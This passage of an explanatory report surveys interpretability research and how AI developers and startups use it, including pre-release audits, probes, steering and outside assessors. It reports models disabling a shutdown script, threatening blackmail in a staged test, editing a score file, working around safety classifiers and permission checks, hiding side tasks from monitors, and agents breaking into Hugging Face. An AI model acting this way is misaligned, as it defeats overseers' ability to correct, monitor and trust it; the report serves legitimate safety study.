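Some methods also received more tuning than others. Mueller and colleagues did not search exhaustively for the best settings of any baseline. Jørgensen and Hansen adjusted their selection procedure after looking at steering results on seven of their forums, but kept AxBench's original LoRA score. In AuditBench, SAEs and activation oracles needed several stages of filtering before an agent could use their output. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the models, and their reported results appear to include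 those 12. A method may rank last because researchers put less work into it, particularly if it is new.

The lack of ground truth is harder to fix. Researchers can test methods on concepts that people have labelled, but these cover a tiny part of what a model represents. They can also build an artificial system whose answers they know, but a method may rank differently on a real model. Chanin found similar instability even among artificial systems. After reasonable changes to how the activations were generated, the correlation between one measure and true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10.

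Planted behaviours have a similar problem. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, which may make a planted flaw easier to find than one that develops gradually over ordinary training. Success also depended heavily on how they planted the flaw. Averaged over all the tools, it fell from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest, and nobody knows which group is closer to a future model whose flaw wasn't planted.

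The scoring can also miss real discoveries. The researchers did not remove the faults Llama already had, and a run counts as a success only if the agent names the planted behaviour. An agent that correctly reports one of Llama's original faults but not the planted behaviour fails the test.

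## What the large AI developers chose

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI produced many of the results described so far but drew different conclusions from them. Anthropic works on nearly every approach at once. Google DeepMind's team gave up trying to explain whole networks and now uses whatever method solves a chosen problem. OpenAI has used SAEs on its commercial models and is also pursuing new models built to be easier to explain.

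Each company pays for its own team, and none publishes what it spends on interpretability. Outsiders have to judge the companies' choices from papers, announcements and system cards, which are the reports developers publish on a new model's abilities and risks.

### Anthropic's goal for 2027

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the company's reasons in an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argued that risks such as deception are hard to rule out while nobody understands how models work. His long-term hope was a kind of brain scan for AI that could check a model for tendencies to lie or seek power. He thought this might take five to ten years, but expected very powerful AI as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore set a nearer goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

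Amodei also makes a commercial argument in the essay. Some customers can't use a model whose decisions nobody can explain, and he gives the example of mortgage lending, where the law requires explanations. He wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain an advantage in such industries, and that competitors who disliked this should invest more in it themselves. He is therefore open about Anthropic's commercial motive, but he doesn't say how much it matters to the company compared with safety.

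Anthropic's researchers have worked on dictionaries, attribution graphs, verbal descriptions of activations, and investigator agents, and people in its fellowship programme have studied neurons. This breadth looks like a hedge against any one method failing. It also lets the company check one method with another. For example, its researchers used an attribution graph to test what a description had suggested about a rigged calculator.

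It is hard to tell how close Anthropic is to the 2027 goal, because checking whether a method detects most of a model's problems requires a full list of them, and no such list exists for a real model. The nearest public substitute is AuditBench, where interpretability tools helped an agent only modestly on the easiest models and made it less successful on those with stricter training. These results are far from reliable detection, though a stronger agent might do better.

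### Internal evidence before a release

Anthropic's clearest use of interpretability is in its pre-release checks. The case that drew the most attention was Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. But it had also become much better at recognising tests, so it might have behaved well only because it was being tested.

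A small team led by Jack Lindsey used steering to test this, subtracting a direction that represents awareness of being tested. Sonnet 4.5 then misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases, so its perfect score had depended at least partly on recognising the tests. Another possible explanation is that the direction also carried some concept related to misbehaviour, and subtracting it caused the bad behaviour directly. Google DeepMind's interpretability team later discussed the case and thought this unlikely but important to check. It also pointed out that SAEs had not beaten ordinary steering vectors on this problem, despite years of work on finding cleaner directions.

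Anthropic used more methods in later system cards. For Claude Opus 4.5, it monitored features to investigate cases where the model had left concerning information out of its answers, including information about Anthropic. For Opus 4.6, it tried activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features as practical tools in its alignment assessment.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic extended the monitoring to the training of Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 4b*, a set of third-party notes on the system card, describes an automated pipeline that picked out SAE features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception, test awareness and distress. The pipeline regularly sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and checked them for these features. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same notes, the SAE read a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, and researchers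 used gradients to estimate which features affected the output. The features had labels like "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

Anthropic was using SAEs for a large practical task a year after Google DeepMind had made them a lower priority. The two decisions are compatible because a probe would probably be better at detecting a single concept, but the pipeline monitors many at once.

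Anthropic also involved interpretability staff in deciding when its own employees could use the model. *Claude Mythos Preview*, an anonymous wiki page that summarises the card, describes a 24-hour wait before the model could run in internal tools such as Claude Code. During the wait, a team drawn from alignment, interpretability and security carried out about 12 quick assessments. The page also quotes a finding that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, the model internally considered that it might be in a test.

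Anthropic has continued to suppress test awareness in newer models. AllThings.How's summary, *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, reports that doing so raised deception more in Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. Outsiders can't repeat such experiments without access to the model's activations. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, cites the steering of Mythos Preview to argue that outside evaluators need this access too. Without it, they may see only how well a model behaves when it recognises that it is being tested.

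In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, and that its internal activity indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. If that is right, the model was not simply unaware of the rule, and explaining the rule more clearly might not help. A transcript alone often can't show whether a model was aware of the rule it broke. But features that represent wrongdoing could also be active because the model is processing a risky situation, so the finding is suggestive rather than conclusive.

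Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, devotes only about four of its more than 200 pages to interpretability analyses of the model's internals. They appear in a part about how far to trust the alignment assessment, which relies mainly on the model's behaviour. For example, monitoring of internal use found that in fewer than 0.01% of completions, the model worked around safety classifiers or launched other agents with permission checks disabled.

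The same card reports that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If written reasoning becomes less trustworthy, evidence from activations becomes more valuable, even if it is imperfect.

### How much test awareness changes

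By November 2026 Anthropic was scoring evidence from model internals across whole sets of audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the process for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10 for test awareness. A score of 1 meant the readings showed no sign of test awareness. Scores of 2 to 5 meant the evidence was weak or the awareness was not connected to anything the model did. A score of 6 or more meant the readings connected the awareness to a specific choice by the model.

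| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more for test awareness |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These percentages measure something narrower than the 29% for Mythos Preview, which counted transcripts in which the model considered that it might be in a test, even if this didn't affect a choice. Comparing 29% with 43% therefore doesn't show how fast test awareness grew.

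cheema complains that the card gives little or no estimate of how test awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. This is a serious gap. Awareness might have made the model more cautious, in which case its good results are too flattering, or it might have made it more willing to take a risky action that it believed to be harmless. A reader who knows only that awareness shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts can't tell which way to correct the results, or by how much. The steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5 was small, but it did give an estimate of the effect.

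### Words the model has not written

In July 2026 Anthropic added a new way to read activations, called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues present it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains it in simpler terms. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes relative to a small change in each input. For example, if raising an activation by 0.1 raises a word's score by 0.2, the entry for that pair is 2.

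For every word in Claude's vocabulary, the J-lens finds the pattern of activations that makes Claude more likely to produce that word later. A researcher can apply it to the activations at one moment to get a list of words, and watch the list change from layer to layer. Each pattern comes with its own word, so researchers don't have to give it a label that may be wrong, as they do with an SAE entry. Anthropic calls the collection of patterns the J-space.

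Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers "8", and the word "spider" appears in the J-space partway through the computation, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains it. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6". In another test, they replaced the "France" pattern with the one for "China" for four different questions, and the answers changed to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. One edit could not have changed all four answers if Claude had stored a separate copy of the country for each kind of question.

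The paper's most important contribution is an experiment testing what the J-space does. This space accounts for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude. When the researchers removed its most active contents at every position, Claude still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a passage about as well as before. But its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, and it became worse at summaries and rhyming poems than a much smaller model. This suggests that much of the reasoning Claude doesn't write down passes through a small part of the model that researchers can read. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on an open model.

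Anthropic has also used the J-lens on safety problems. In one staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and discovered that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The unmodified model never resorted to blackmail, but the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space before it had written anything. When the researchers switched off the patterns related to testing, it sometimes threatened blackmail. In the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score. The word "manipulation" appeared in its J-space as it typed the false values.

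The method can only find concepts that correspond to a single token, and Anthropic calls it an approximation. A more worrying limit follows from one of the paper's experiments. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, Claude named the wrong language for a Spanish passage but kept writing fluent Spanish. Skills a model has practised heavily can evidently bypass the J-space. A harmful habit might do the same, so a list without alarming words is not good evidence that the model is safe.

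The comparison with a workspace comes from a theory of human consciousness, in which information becomes consciously accessible when the brain shares it widely. Anthropic invited comment from Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they see several close similarities. The safety uses don't depend on the comparison, and Anthropic does not claim to have shown that Claude has experiences.

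### Steering in a product

Anthropic has also planned to use steering on its customers' requests. The system card for Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, disclosed a limit on requests related to building highly capable AI, such as designing training systems. According to the card, as quoted in the DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic would make the model less effective at such work through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". It would not notify users when this happened.

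In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes a massive negative reaction, after which Anthropic changed the policy within 48 hours. The system now visibly switches such requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has legitimate reasons not to help others build frontier models, and suspects its motives are a mixture of safety and competition. The episode shows that steering can be technically ready for a product and still be unacceptable to customers, because someone who receives a worse answer can't tell that the developer made it worse on purpose.

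### What Google DeepMind stopped and started

Google DeepMind's interpretability team once aimed to explain neural networks almost completely. In December 2025 it announced that it had given up this goal for "pragmatic interpretability". The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of very capable AI, chooses a proxy task that today's models can perform, and accepts any method that makes progress on it.

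The team gave two main reasons. Rapid progress in AI had made once-hypothetical safety problems available for study and left less time to solve them. The team also judged that the field's useful results had come from partial explanations. Networks seemed to have some clear structure that explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that nobody had made much progress on.

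SAEs were the team's main example of what had gone wrong. It had spent much of 2024 on them, largely trying to reduce reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. In hindsight, it didn't know what a lower but still imperfect error meant for anyone using an SAE. It learned more from practical tests such as the one on harmful prompts, so it cut back its SAE research. It still considers SAEs a powerful way to discover things nobody thought to look for. In the same month as its announcement, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a large collection of SAEs and transcoders for its open Gemma 3 models.

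Under the new approach, researchers should try prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and probes before anything more complicated. Those exploring out of curiosity should set a time limit, often about two weeks, and then look for a task on which the insight makes a difference. The team also became more sceptical of studies on very small models like GPT-2 small, because their quirks may not carry over to the most capable models.

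In one investigation, this took the team far from traditional interpretability. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems, and the instructions warned that the machine would shut down before it could finish. The model sometimes found and disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The team first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that Gemini was simply confused about whether the maths or the shutdown took priority. When the researchers made clear in the prompt that the shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

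The explanation held for Gemini but perhaps not for every model. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification. Google DeepMind's researchers suspected that models trained mainly for coding treat the script as a puzzle to solve, but they couldn't test this because they had no access to those models' weights.

The team denied that it changed course to prove its worth to Google, and said that it has a lot of freedom to pursue what it believes will matter in the long run. It also acknowledged that its access to Google's best models and computing power affects which projects it chooses. Members of the team disagreed about how much open-ended science to keep. The announcement described complete explanation as one bet among many and did not call for work on it to stop.

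### Probes for Gemini

The clearest product of this approach is the probe, one of the simplest tools in interpretability. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe developing probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe needs little extra computation because it reuses activations that the model has to compute anyway.

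The researchers found that existing probes worked on short inputs but often failed on long ones. The reason is easiest to see in a probe that gives every token a score and averages the scores. Suppose a request has 100 tokens, of which 10 score 6 because they concern an attack and the rest score 0:

average = (10 × 6) / 100 = 0.6

If a user hides the same 10 tokens in a document of 100,000 tokens, the average falls to 0.0006, and the probe misses them. More advanced probes learn which tokens to weight more heavily, but a very long input can still dilute the signal. One of the new designs therefore uses the highest score, which is 6 in both cases, instead of an average. But a long harmless document is more likely to contain a token that scores high by accident.

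No single design change was enough for the probes to handle long conversations and jailbreaks. They also needed varied training data. The team got the best balance of accuracy and cost by combining a probe with a language model prompted to classify requests. In such a system, the probe can decide the clear cases and pass only the doubtful ones to the slower, more expensive language model.

Google drew on these findings for probes it put into publicly used versions of Gemini. This is the strongest case of interpretability reaching a Google product, although a probe doesn't explain how Gemini works. Google has said little about how well the probes perform, such as how often they flag harmless requests.

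Anthropic reached a similar design at about the same time. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) combines linear probes with separate classifiers in two stages. Checks that need little computation screen all traffic, and only suspicious exchanges go to the second stage. Anthropic reported a 40-fold reduction in computation compared with running its full classifier on everything, and a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. The two companies have very different research programmes, yet both use activations to detect misuse in their products. The likely reason is that probes suit this task well, since the developer knows what to look for, can collect examples of it, and has to check an enormous number of requests.

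### OpenAI's features and sparse models

OpenAI's work has moved between explaining its existing models and building simpler ones. In June 2024 it described an SAE with 16 million entries for GPT-4. When researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. An SAE that degrades predictions this much can't replace the model's activations, but it can still help researchers find a single important feature.

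OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) to investigate a problem other researchers had found: a model trained on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, can begin to behave badly on unrelated questions. OpenAI's researchers trained copies of GPT-4o on incorrect answers and used the SAE to compare the model's activations before and after this training. They then steered the models with the features that had changed most.

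One feature, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, had an especially strong effect. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the badly trained copies made such answers less common. The bad training data had apparently strengthened a kind of character that GPT-4o had already learned to imitate. The researchers found that further training on a few hundred good examples restored a badly trained copy's original behaviour.

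This is good evidence that SAEs are useful for discovery, because the method found the villain without being set up to look for one. The researchers suggested that such features could serve as an early warning during training. However, they had caused the problem deliberately, and proposing a warning system does not mean that developers use it on every model. For monitoring models at work, OpenAI has put more public emphasis on reading their written reasoning.

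The weight-sparse models of November 2025 are a longer-term bet, since they need so much computing power that they are far from replacing commercial ones. OpenAI's stated reason for building them is that ordinary models are too tangled to take apart reliably. The poor reconstruction of GPT-4 may also have encouraged its researchers to look for an alternative to SAEs, but this is an inference from the order of events.

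In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings in August. In November OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four outside assessors. Two of them, Goodfire and Transluce, specialise in interpretability.

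The timing suggests that the agreements were a response to the break-in, but doesn't prove it. Outside assessors can also offer independence, so the agreements don't show that OpenAI considers its own interpretability team inadequate. The assessors can publish their findings, but OpenAI sets the scope of the work with them, can remove confidential information, and can ask them to delay publication.

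## What companies that sell interpretability chose

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI can treat interpretability as one of the costs of building their models. A company that sells interpretability needs customers who will pay for it directly. These customers usually have their own model and a problem to fix. Goodfire, the best-documented case, has changed both its product and its preferred methods in two years. Guide Labs, another startup, builds models meant to be readable from the start. Transluce studies many of the same questions as Goodfire but is a nonprofit.

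### From Ember to Silico

Goodfire started in 2024 with a $7 million seed round, which it says Lightspeed Venture Partners led. Its website later advertised $59 million in backing from Menlo, Lightspeed, Anthropic and others. In February 2026, Goodfire announced another $150 million, at a $1.25 billion valuation, in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. B Capital led this round, with other investors including Salesforce Ventures and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Techmeme's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B*, which relays a Bloomberg report, puts the total raised at $209 million.

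The list of new investors in the February announcement doesn't include Anthropic by name, though it ends with "others". Anthropic's earlier investment still gives it a stake in a company that does research much like its own and now also works with OpenAI.

Goodfire announced an early product, Ember, in December 2024 (Balsam, Deng and colleagues, *Goodfire Ember*). It was an interface built on SAEs that let developers search a dictionary of features for an open model such as Llama and make a feature stronger or weaker. By February 2026 Goodfire was describing a broader platform for getting insights from models and data, changing a model's behaviour, and monitoring the model in use.

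The platform is now called Silico. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes it as a workspace for training and debugging models, with an agent that plans and runs experiments on them. Silico has versions for language models, for the life sciences, and for robotics and vision. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, a podcast episode with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, Silico began as an internal tool and costs enterprise customers $1,000 per seat per month. Goodfire also sends its own engineers to work on customers' models, and these projects can easily cost more than $1 million each.

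One possible reason Goodfire's method changed along with its product is that its researchers lost confidence in SAEs, but the evidence is mixed. The notes to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a February 2026 podcast with Goodfire's Myra Deng and Mark Bissell, discuss why SAE features sometimes do worse than classifiers trained on raw activations. However, Goodfire did not argue that neurons are readable without a second model until October and November, too late to explain the new platform. In the month it retired its SAE demo, Goodfire still called SAEs a core tool of interpretability. It had just collected 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, to explore the concepts inside it.

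Goodfire's customers are probably a better explanation. An SAE works only for the model it was trained on, so a ready-made dictionary for Llama is useless to a company with a DNA or robotics model. An agent with many methods can work on all of these models, and Goodfire can replace a method without replacing the product. Selling seats also requires less of its engineers' time than working on each customer's model. This is an inference from the order of events, but it fits Goodfire's statement that it isn't attached to any single technique.

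### Personal data at Rakuten

The best-documented sale is Goodfire's to Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agent before processing the messages further. For privacy reasons, Goodfire could not train its detector on real customers' messages, so it used artificial ones written by a language model. The detector then had to work on real messages in English and Japanese.

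Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (October 2025) describes a small "sidecar" model, Llama 3.1 8B, that processes each message alongside the main model. A probe uses the sidecar's activations to classify each token as part of a piece of personal data or not. The researchers compared probes on the raw activations with probes on the features of an SAE they had trained on English and Japanese text.

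The SAE probes did better, and their advantage was largest when they moved from artificial to real messages. This is the reverse of what Google DeepMind found with harmful prompts, and it surprised Goodfire too. The researchers suggest four possible reasons:

- The difference between artificial and real messages may be larger than the differences in earlier tests.
- Their dictionary was smaller, with 8 entries for every number in the activations, where most earlier studies used 32.
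- Their probes judged single tokens, not whole prompts.
- Much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support.

The second reason would also help explain why probes on raw activations sometimes work better. Suppose the training data contain 200 addresses. If a large dictionary splits "address" into 20 narrower entries, a probe has only about ten examples of each to learn from, and it may miss a kind of address that was rare in training. A probe on raw activations doesn't have this problem, and it can also use information that the SAE fails to reconstruct. On English-only data, Goodfire's SAE probes did not beat the raw ones. The SAE probes' advantage may depend on Japanese, but the researchers used different SAEs for this comparison, which could also explain the result.

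As a baseline that needs no interpretability, Goodfire also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model considerably smaller than the sidecar, to find personal data. DeBERTa matched the SAE probes at marking the exact boundaries of each item and beat them at catching at least half of each item. Goodfire argues that the probes are easier to extend, because adding one to detect a new kind of data has almost no running cost, while retraining DeBERTa might make it worse at its existing job.

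The SAE probe looks better when compared with prompting. It had an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% when the researchers asked the same Llama model to find the personal data. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged items that are correct and the share of real items that are flagged.) The result shows that the activations contain information that prompting doesn't bring out. But DeBERTa is the fairer comparison, because the probe had been trained for the task and the prompted model had not.

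Goodfire calculated that the probe was about 10 times cheaper to run than GPT-5 Mini and about 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1, which both did the job about as well when prompted. Goodfire's customer story gives the range as 15 to 500 times. These figures use 2025 prices. Most of the saving comes from using a small model, so a raw-activation probe would save as much. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes, which Goodfire calls the first known use of SAEs by a business to screen a language model's data.

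### Discoveries in biology and faults in training data

Customers in the life sciences want to find out what their models have learned. One of Goodfire's first customers was Prima Mente, a startup with a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from cfDNA, the loose fragments of DNA that circulate in blood. According to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026), Goodfire found that the model relies mainly on fragment length, which the scientific literature had not linked to the diagnosis.

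Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained for general use in its field). Doctors can test on new patients whether fragment length is a useful sign of Alzheimer's, without using the model or trusting Goodfire's method. This makes biology a good market for imperfect interpretability tools. Until someone does that testing, though, the finding is only a candidate for a diagnostic test.

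The same page lists other results with scientific models. Goodfire found features in Evo 2, a DNA model from the nonprofit Arc Institute, that correspond to known biological concepts, and the work appeared in *Nature*. Goodfire also used feedback from a model's internals to make a generator of new materials produce about 30% more viable candidates. The February funding announcement lists the Arc Institute, the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft as partners but doesn't include how much any of them pays.

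In another project, Goodfire looked for faults in training data before they reached a model. Ai2, a nonprofit AI research institute, described the work in September 2026. Developers often finish a chat model with preference training, which shows it pairs of answers and pushes it towards the better one. Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of pairs and predict everything the model will learn from them. Before a full training run, Goodfire's method, "predictive data debugging", estimates which behaviours the pairs will strengthen.

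Goodfire tried it on Ai2's model Olmo 3. Preference training had improved Olmo's general abilities but also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as those presented as fiction. The researchers traced part of this to training pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one did not. They then tested changes to the data meant to restore the refusals while keeping the other improvements.

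The method also revealed that Olmo had become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish, a change that people would be unlikely to test for.

Ai2 publishes its training data, its training recipes and versions of the model from different stages, so Goodfire could change one part and measure the effect against the official model. Most commercial developers keep all of this secret. They would have to give Goodfire access or run the tools themselves, which may be one reason to sell a platform as well as a service. The Olmo project was a demonstration on public material, so it provides little evidence of what developers will pay.

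### Guiding what a model learns

Goodfire calls its larger ambition "intentional design", which means using interpretability to control what a model learns during training. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, gives the example of a model trained on text in which someone solves maths problems while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training teaches the model both the maths and the pirate talk, although the developer may want only the maths.

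The first step is to estimate what a piece of text would teach. During training, an algorithm computes the gradient, which gives the change in the model's error for a small increase in each activation. Goodfire combines it with an SAE. If f is the strength of a dictionary entry at one token, d its direction and g the gradient there, then:

effect = f × (d · g), averaged over all tokens

Suppose at one token a "maths" entry has f = 2 and d · g = −0.5, and a "pirate speech" entry has f = 3 and d · g = −0.2. Their effects are −1.0 and −0.6. Both are negative, so strengthening either feature would reduce the error, and training will tend to strengthen both. Because the entries are labelled, a developer could in principle ask for less pirate speech and have software find the part of the update to change.

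Simply deleting the pirate direction from the gradient doesn't work for long, because training still rewards pirate speech and the model learns another way to represent it. McGrath writes that other algorithms avoid this problem, but that current techniques handle only relatively simple behaviours. He also admits that developers could prevent the pirate speech in other ways, such as generating maths solutions without it. Intentional design will matter more if it can catch lessons in the data that developers miss.

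### The 58% and the 90-fold saving

Goodfire's main evidence so far is a project on hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to correct its own mistakes. Their "features" are the outputs of probes, not SAE entries. The method works as follows:

1. Gemma answers a question. One probe marks each factual claim in the answer, and a second estimates the probability that the claim is false.
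2. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma has to keep, retract or correct it, and write out the response.
3. Another probe scores the response. There is one for retractions and one for corrections.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The probes were trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model that searched the web to check Gemma's claims. The reward multiplies the probe's score by two scores from the original Gemma, one for whether the response is readable and one for whether it is on topic. A response that scores zero on either gets no reward, even if the probe rates it highly.

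The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, without lowering Gemma's scores on standard benchmarks. On its website, Goodfire attributes this result to using interpretability to guide training, but only part of it comes from the training:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gemma makes fewer false claims in the first place | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
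| Corrections fix the claims they address | 13 |

The last two need the probes to keep running whenever someone uses the model. The system also writes 32 versions of each correction and keeps the one the probes score highest. When Prasad and colleagues tried the monitoring on the original Gemma, before retraining, hallucinations fell by roughly 31%. Monitoring alone therefore accounts for about half of the 58% reduction, and a customer who ran the retrained model without the probes would get less than that 58%.

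The claim of 90 times lower cost covers only the scoring of each correction, comparing a probe with Gemini 2.5 Pro. If scoring one correction cost 9 cents with Gemini and 0.1 cents with the probe, scoring a million would cost $90,000 with Gemini and $1,000 with the probe. But the developer would first have to pay for the Gemini labels used to train the probe, so the saving is large only when training the model takes many more scores than the probe needs labels, as reinforcement learning usually does. The saving would also be smaller compared with a cheaper judge than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

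### Can a model learn to fool the probe?

Many safety researchers object to training a model against a detector. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever a probe detects signs of lying. The model could lower the penalty by lying less or by representing its lies in a way the probe can't detect, and training rewards both equally. If the model learns to do the second, the detector no longer works, and the developer may believe the problem is solved.

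Goodfire accepts that simple versions of the idea fail in this way. In its hallucination project, it ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The model in training writes a correction, the frozen copy processes it, and the probes use only the frozen copy's activations. The model in training can't improve its score by changing its own representations, because only the words it writes affect the score. It could still learn to write false corrections that the frozen copy treats as true. Goodfire reports that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probes could still detect hallucinations in the trained model's own activations.

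This is good evidence on hallucinations, but the answer may not apply to deception. A frozen copy can be used to judge whether a statement looks false because the statement is in the text. But an intention to deceive is in the model that wrote the text, and another model reading the same text may not have it. To detect the intention, the probe would have to read the model being trained, and the original objection would apply again.

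Developers who use interpretability to train a model could also lose an independent check on it. The same tools may no longer reveal what is wrong with the model, just as an exam is a poor test of pupils who have practised on the same questions. McGrath proposes using some tools for training and others for testing. Tools for training have to take little compute, so these might be SAEs, transcoders and parameter decomposition. Slower tools, such as activation readers and investigator agents, could test the finished model.

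McGrath notes that the two sets of tools may share assumptions, so training that defeats one could weaken the other. He also calls all such solutions hypothetical until someone has tested them extensively. Current activation readers, which he would keep for testing, often produce false details. For now, a developer who trains with interpretability would lose some of its value as a check without having a proven replacement.

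### Building an explanation into the model

Guide Labs avoids part of this problem by changing the model's design. The San Francisco startup released an open language model, Steerling-8B, in early 2026. It must pass most of the information behind each prediction through a layer of concepts that people can inspect, so nobody has to train an SAE afterwards to look for them. Developers can also turn a concept up or down directly.

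A concept layer resembles OpenAI's weight-sparse models in that both build in some structure before training. But weight-sparse models aim to make the computation itself simple, while a concept layer shows what information the model uses and leaves much of the surrounding computation unexplained. If the design lets information that fits none of the concepts bypass the layer, the explanation is incomplete, and if it doesn't, the model may perform worse.

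Goodfire works on models that customers already have, including very large ones. Guide Labs needs customers to adopt a new kind of model, which is a lot to ask when companies with far more computing power make the most capable models. Its approach makes most sense for customers, for example in lending or medicine, who need an explanation of every decision and can accept a less capable model.

### OpenAI's interest in Goodfire

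Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, has criticized the largest AI developers. In MIT Technology Review's *This startup’s new mechanistic interpretability tool lets you debug LLMs*, he says their dominant view is that more computing power and data are all anyone needs to reach human-level AI. In 2026 one of these developers tried to buy Goodfire.

After the security breaches of that summer, OpenAI's staff were struggling to understand why its agents had behaved as they did. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The acquisition price under discussion was more than four times Goodfire's February valuation. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who wrote Goodfire's essay on readable neurons, according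 to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

Goodfire was studying the same kind of failure. In September it published *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), which describes probes that detect reward hacking and opens with the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report by The Information that the talks ended because Goodfire thought it could be more valuable in another way and declined. He tells readers to draw their own conclusions about the company's motives. Goodfire may have wanted to stay independent, or it may have believed it would be worth more later. It would probably have found it harder to work for OpenAI's competitors as part of OpenAI.

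### Assessors inside OpenAI

Goodfire is nonetheless one of the four outside assessors that OpenAI announced on 16 November. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, defines an embedded assessment in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* as one that gives independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. It recommends that these assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months.

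OpenAI's first agreements are more limited. The table combines its descriptions, as Mowshowitz quotes them, with terms that the assessors have published.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs by analysing model internals | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire also publishes some |
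| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks; public report, but only on released models |

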